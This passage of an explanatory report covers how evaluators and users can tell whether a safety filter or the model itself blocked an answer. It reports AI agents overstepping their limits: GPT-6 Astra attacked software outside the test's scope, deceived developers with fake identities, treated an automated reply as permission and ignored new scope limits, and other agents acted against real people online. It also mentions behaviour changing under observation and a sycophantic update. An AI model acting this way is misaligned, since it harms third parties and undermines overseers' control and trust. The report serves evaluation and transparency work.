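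A marginal contribution also depends on how strict the filter is. The team had saved Jev's scores as well as its verdicts, so they could calculate the results for other thresholds. Raising the input filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 would have reduced refusals of safe prompts from 10.8% to 4.0%, but increased the share of harmful prompts that got an answer from 2.4% to 4.6%. When they chose a threshold using 60% of the prompts, with a 10% limit on refusals of safe ones, the system refused 14% of the safe prompts in the remaining set. An evaluator should therefore choose the threshold on one set of prompts and measure the filter's contribution on another.

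The choice of harmless prompts matters as much. Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard on 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 100 harmless prompts selected because filters tend to block them by mistake. WildGuard blocked 13 of the ordinary prompts and 78 of the others, while Llama Guard blocked 1 and 10. WildGuard also caught more of the harmful text requests, blocking 100 to Llama Guard's 81.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra with the filter off

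An evaluator who can't remove a model's safety training can still turn off the filter and measure the first model alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a test on September 28, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people later install or use. AISI ran the test before Astra's public release, in a simulation that didn't touch any live systems.

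AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

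The 29.2% corresponds to the 30 harmful answers in the invented example, which came from a trained model with no filter. It isn't the rate for the public product, which has standard safeguards designed to block this behaviour. To measure how much those safeguards add, AISI would have to repeat the runs with the classifiers on.

Turning off the classifiers also makes it easier to compare the models, because a stronger or weaker filter can't explain the difference between them. But the difference could come from Astra's skill rather than a greater willingness to attack, since completing an attack takes skill and Astra appears to be a much better hacker than Sol.

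The evidence comes from another AISI test with the safeguards disabled, in which models had to take control of part of a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Sol may therefore have started some attacks in the supply-chain test that it couldn't finish. Counting attempts separately from completed attacks would help show how much of the gap comes from skill. However, AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned activity more often in general, which suggests that skill at finishing attacks isn't the whole explanation.

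Evaluators can also see more of the first model's reasoning when they run it without the filter. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If a classifier had stopped the run at the first sign of an attack, the evaluators might not have seen this. According to Help Net Security, Astra sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target even after AISI gave it new instructions limiting it to a list of local systems.

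The test measures the first model without its filter. AISI considers the test's main limitation to be that Astra may have detected signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them.

A more realistic environment can be dangerous when the filter is off. In an earlier cybersecurity test, AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. According to OpenAI, AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability". Mobile Europe quotes AISI as saying that such configurations were common practice in frontier evaluations and didn't reflect how companies offer these models to the public.

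AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, it counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. An evaluator who turns off a filter to measure the first model alone therefore needs some other barrier between the model and the outside world, such as the simulation AISI used for Astra.

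## How can an outside user tell which component acted?

Unlike an evaluator who runs both components, an outside user can't switch off the filter or see its decisions. The best evidence available to the user is usually a label from the provider, such as a code for a blocked request or the name of the model that answered. If the model's weights are public, the user can also compare the product's outputs with those of a downloaded copy. Statistical tests that try to identify a model from its text provide weaker evidence, and a model's own explanation of a block often has very little value as evidence.

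### Anthropic's codes and labels

When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the developer's software receives the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists three categories from the model's launch: cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A category is strong evidence that a filter acted, because it identifies the classifier responsible.

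A refusal without a category may have come from either the model or a classifier. Bricken and colleagues write that the model's own refusals have the same stop reason as a classifier's block, and that the details of a block can be missing. Another of Anthropic's guides describes the model's refusals as ordinary text and reserves that stop reason for classifiers. Until Anthropic reconciles these descriptions, developers should count uncategorised refusals separately from those they can attribute to the model or a classifier.

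In Anthropic's own apps, automatic fallback to another model is on by default. The app shows a notice when the model changes and labels each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The name also narrows down which classifier caused the switch. If the user started with Claude Opus 5.5, the cybersecurity classifiers switch to Opus 4.8, while those for biology and frontier model development switch to Opus 5. The app then stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back, so later answers are evidence about that model, even if the questions are harmless.

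A user can't tell from the model's name which text triggered the classifier, and it may be text the user didn't type. If someone asks for a summary of ten files and the model switches, a passage in one of the files may have triggered the classifier.

In the API, fallback is off unless the developer turns it on in each request. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. A user might then get an answer from Opus 4.8 on the first attempt and a refusal after pressing "retry", even though Fable 5's classifier blocked both attempts. In a product that runs several agents at once, only the blocked agent switches models, so the finished work can combine text from two models.

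A developer who has configured fallback receives the answering model's name, a marker at each switch, and a list of every attempt with its token counts. The marker is the least reliable of these because it is missing when an earlier block sends a whole turn straight to the fallback model. The guide also describes the switch as invisible when a classifier blocks a streamed answer before any text appears. The list of attempts covers both cases. In the guide's sample response, the list shows 408 input tokens and no output tokens for Fable 5, followed by 264 output tokens for Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 wrote the whole answer. A researcher who recorded only the requested model would wrongly credit the answer to Fable 5.

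A user can conclude from a missing label that nothing intervened only if the provider labels every intervention. Anthropic did not do this with the first version of Fable 5's safeguard on frontier model development.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2

In February 2026, OpenAI began sending some requests to a different model before all of its software could notify users. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 5, 2026) warned that automated monitors for suspicious cyber activity might affect developers and security professionals. In its GPT-5.3-Codex documentation, OpenAI explained that flagged requests could go to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. At first, only an alpha version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice. OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days, and API request logs included the name of the model that answered.

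In a Hacker News discussion, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user says Codex suddenly became slower and felt different. After turning on logging, the user found a response from February 12 with the name of a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. The log is good evidence of which model answered, but it doesn't show why OpenAI switched models.

Without the log, the change in speed would have been weak evidence. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user estimated that GPT-5.3-Codex itself was about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex and hoped this was only a launch-day problem. Safety checks can also delay an answer without a change of model.

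OpenAI applied some of its early checks to whole accounts, so a harmless question could go to GPT-5.2 because of what the user had asked earlier. The company planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. Subscribers soon lost the chance to repeat the comparison because OpenAI withdrew both models from Codex subscriptions. By June, KenkoGeek (2026) was asking in an OpenAI forum thread about the withdrawal for GPT-5.3-Codex to be brought back.

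According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can temporarily withdraw access to a current API model with high cyber capabilities if suspicious activity passes a threshold. Requests then return the error code "cyber_policy" instead of an answer from another model. The code is clear evidence that OpenAI's safeguards, not the model, stopped the request, but the request itself may not have been suspicious. If a business doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so one employee's requests can fail because of another's.

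OpenAI can also reject individual requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. The error may arrive while an answer is streaming, and the partial answer then shows the user that the first model had started to respond.

ChatGPT and Codex have different safeguards from the API. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra check can delay a response before the product shows or withholds it. The notice users see doesn't mean that OpenAI has found a violation. In an earlier version of the page, from June 2026, the wording for withheld material was "This content can't be shown". According to that version, many flagged requests could temporarily put every request on an account through the check, and activity in Codex could affect ChatGPT.

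The June version also described a button for retrying with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promised not to switch models silently through this button, but the promise doesn't cover switches made any other way. The button is better for attribution than the February arrangement because the user chooses the switch and knows about it.

When a provider gives no label, users can still try to tell filter blocks from model refusals by observing the system's behavior, but their conclusions are less certain than those based on a documented code.

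### DeepSeek-R1 outside its app

Lin describes how filters in the official DeepSeek-R1 app interrupt or overwrite some political answers. A user with enough hardware can run the model without those filters. If the downloaded model answers a question that the app withholds, something in the app is probably blocking the answer. If the downloaded model also refuses, the restriction is probably in its weights, although the app's filter might also have blocked an answer if the model had given one.

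Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the restrictions that remain when R1 runs outside the app. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive topics from an archive of 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write others. To exclude ordinary safety refusals, they discarded any question that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. They then kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left 10,030 English prompts.

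R1 gave a stock reply favourable to China for 97.3% of these prompts and explicitly refused the other 2.7%. In both cases, its chain of thought was empty. A researcher who searched the replies only for refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship.

The 10,030 prompts include only those that R1 censored, so they don't show how often it censors sensitive questions. To measure that rate, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions in 86 categories, including every question in 66 of them. The rate for the Great Leap Forward was about 67%. Because the topics were chosen for their sensitivity, these figures can't be extended to political questions in general.

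The selection also complicates the comparison of languages. When the 10,030 prompts were translated, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. No language could have exceeded the English rate, which was 100% because of how the prompts were selected. The results show that R1 left many of these prompts uncensored in Korean and Farsi, but not that it censors English questions most heavily.

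Other open models also restrict answers without refusing. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested nine models from five laboratories. Within one family, refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while answers moved closer to Chinese government positions. Another language model scored how slanted the answers were. On a related task with eight categories, language-model judges agreed with a human rater only 54–57% of the time, so the size of the shift is uncertain, though the fall in refusals comes from a separate count.

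Frank paired each sensitive question with a similar one about a Western subject, matching the Tiananmen killings, for example, with the Kent State shootings. If a system answers one question fully and evades the other, the difference probably comes from the topic rather than the form of the question. An outside user could make the same comparison with a commercial product. It would show that the system treats the topics differently, but not whether the model or the filter was responsible.

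### A chain of thought that doesn't match the answer

If a product shows the chain of thought, the user can check whether topics in the reasoning are missing from the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this with R1 through DeepSeek's official API in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from the same archive of deleted articles and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each.

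Twelve requests returned neither a chain of thought nor an answer. The API rejected four of them with the error "Content Exists Risk", which is good evidence of a filter. The other eight produced blank replies, which could have come from a filter or a technical fault.

In another 72 cases, or 11% of the total, the chain of thought contained words from the topic but the answer contained none. Qiu and colleagues interpret the mismatches they found as signs of covert filtering. However, R1's training could also lead it to discuss a topic in its reasoning and then avoid it in the answer, and a component that replaced the answer could produce the same text. Qiu and colleagues asked whether the suppression came mainly from the model's training or from external moderation, but an outside user can't tell from the official API's responses.

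The keyword count is also crude, because an answer can address a topic in different words. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics produced this kind of mismatch, but if the true rate for harmless topics were also 11%, a sample of 20 would still contain no mismatches about 10% of the time. A score for how many keywords carried over from the chain of thought to the answer is better evidence. It was lower for the sensitive topics, and the differences were statistically significant.

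Qiu and colleagues also gave each chain of thought to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model, and treated V3's response as the answer R1 should have written. Words such as "objective", "dimension" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's responses but not in R1's. Suppression could explain this, but V3 is a different model and was responding to a piece of reasoning instead of the original question. It may have used evaluative words because it was reviewing that reasoning.

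The two studies of R1 also conflict. In Qiu and colleagues' test, whenever a prompt got a response, the chain of thought contained relevant words. Naseh and colleagues found mostly empty chains of thought on similar topics, including for the prompts they translated into Chinese. The difference may come from the wording of the prompts, or from how DeepSeek was running R1 behind its API at the time.

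Naseh and colleagues found more censorship than Qiu and colleagues partly because the two papers define censorship differently, since the twelve failed requests don't include stock replies. Qiu and colleagues suggest the gap arose because Naseh and colleagues used *distilled* models, smaller models trained on R1's outputs, which may have had stricter moderation. This is incorrect, because Naseh and colleagues built their set from the full R1's replies, and the distilled models censored at most 0.3% of the same prompts.

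### Version, instructions and host

The results for the distilled models show how easily a comparison with open weights can mislead. DeepSeek released six of these models under names that begin with "DeepSeek-R1", and the smallest is tempting for a home test because it needs far less hardware than the full model. A user who compared it with the official app would find almost no censorship in the download and might wrongly conclude that filters caused all of the app's censorship.

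DeepSeek-V3 fell between the two, giving stock replies to 12.9% of the prompts (1,296) and refusing 0.5% (48). Naseh and colleagues ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure, whose filter blocked prompts in one of the safety tests described earlier. A similar filter might account for some of the refusals, but it is unlikely to have produced the stock replies, which praised China.

A small amount of training can also give one of two otherwise similar models a restriction that the other lacks. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored exchanges about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 examples for teaching a 7-billion-parameter model to reason. The resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science stayed about the same. Matching benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that two copies of a model have the same restrictions.

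The app's hidden instructions can also cause a difference. Suppose an app's prompt includes an instruction not to discuss elections, and the downloaded copy runs without it. The app then declines a question about voting that the downloaded copy answers. The app's model wrote that refusal because it was following its prompt, but a user might infer that a filter blocked the answer.

A user who can't run a large model may use a copy hosted by another company. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a host can serve a compressed, modified or substituted model under the original name without the customer being able to tell. The host may also add its own instructions and filters. The user is then comparing two complete systems, and any part of either could cause a difference between them.

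A comparison is most informative when it uses the same model version, instructions and sampling settings in both places and repeats each question several times. However, a user can rarely confirm that the instructions match, because companies often keep them secret.

### Asking the model about a block

A model can't reliably tell a user why a request was blocked, because the filter is a separate program and its verdict doesn't enter the model's prompt unless the product puts it there. If an input filter stopped the request, the model never ran on it. When the user asks about the refusal on the next turn, the model has only a conversation in which an assistant apparently declined, and it has to guess the reason.

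The model's guess about why a question was refused may sound convincing even when it is wrong. Suppose someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and a filter wrongly blocks the question because it resembles a request about chemical weapons. If the user asks why, the model might say that it doesn't give advice on hazardous chemicals. That explanation fits the refusal in the conversation, but the model didn't make that decision and may normally answer questions about cleaners.

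After a fallback, a different model may be giving the explanation. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the less capable model, so that model normally answers questions about the switch. It can describe Anthropic's safeguards if it learned about them in training or can look them up, but it can't determine from general knowledge alone which one acted in this case.

A developer could add the refusal category to the next prompt, and the model could then report it accurately, but the evidence would still come from the category, which the developer could show to the user directly. Providers are well placed to measure how accurately models explain blocks without seeing the category. They could take blocks from their logs, ask the models for the reasons, and count how often the replies match the recorded categories.

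### Fingerprinting a system

A *behavioural fingerprint* is a pattern in a system's responses that can help identify the model behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis cite one tool, LLMmap, that distinguished 42 versions of language models with more than 95% accuracy. The identification is only probable, and even a good test gives many false alarms in a product that rarely switches models. Suppose a fallback model writes 1% of a product's answers, the main model writes the rest, and a test is right 95% of the time for both. In 10,000 answers, the test would correctly flag 95 from the fallback model and wrongly flag 495 from the main model, so only 16% of the flagged answers would have come from the fallback model.

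More tests can increase confidence if the system stays the same while the user runs them. Ristea and Mavroudis define the system as everything that can affect its behaviour, including the weights, instructions, filters, software and hardware. Providers can change any of these without changing the public name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model kept the same general name, so users couldn't tell which version they were using.

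Ristea and Mavroudis measured how often such changes appear in OpenAI's own records. Some API responses include a "system fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that handled the request. From March to May 2026, they collected 69,600 codes for six model names, using the same prompt, settings and account each time. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the most common appeared in 18.8% of its responses. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes.

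These results show that a fixed model name, even one with a date, can refer to more than one serving configuration. A new code might reflect only different hardware or software, so the model's behaviour didn't necessarily change 37 or 223 times. An outside user can't treat a new code as a sign of a new model or filter. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API.

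A test that reliably detects a change in behaviour may still not show which component changed. If a product starts refusing more medical questions, its provider may have retrained the model, edited its instructions or made the filter stricter. A provider that knows the test questions could also make a new system answer them as the old one did.

*Cryptographic attestation* could provide much stronger evidence. The provider would run the model in protected hardware that signs each answer and ties the signature to a specific configuration. If that configuration included the filter, a user could verify that neither the model nor the filter had changed between two tests. But only the provider can set this up, and Ristea and Mavroudis write that AI systems lack the key-management infrastructure it would need at commercial scale.

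### Evidence available to an outside user

The signals run roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Signal | What it supports | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal category or policy error code | The provider's safeguards stopped the request | A file, earlier activity or another user may have triggered them |
| The answering model's name in a label or log | That model wrote the answer, or at least the end of it | The name alone may not explain the switch |
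| The app withholds an answer that the downloaded model gives | Something in the app caused the difference | Hidden instructions or a different version, not a filter |
| The downloaded model refuses or gives a stock reply | Training restricts the answer | The host may have added a filter or changed the model |
| A topic appears in the chain of thought but not in the answer | The answer leaves out something the model wrote | Training and filtering can produce the same text |
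| A behavioural fingerprint | One model is more likely than another to have answered | Rare switches and unannounced changes to the system |
| The model's explanation of a block | Possibly the provider's general policy | The model may never have received the filter's decision |
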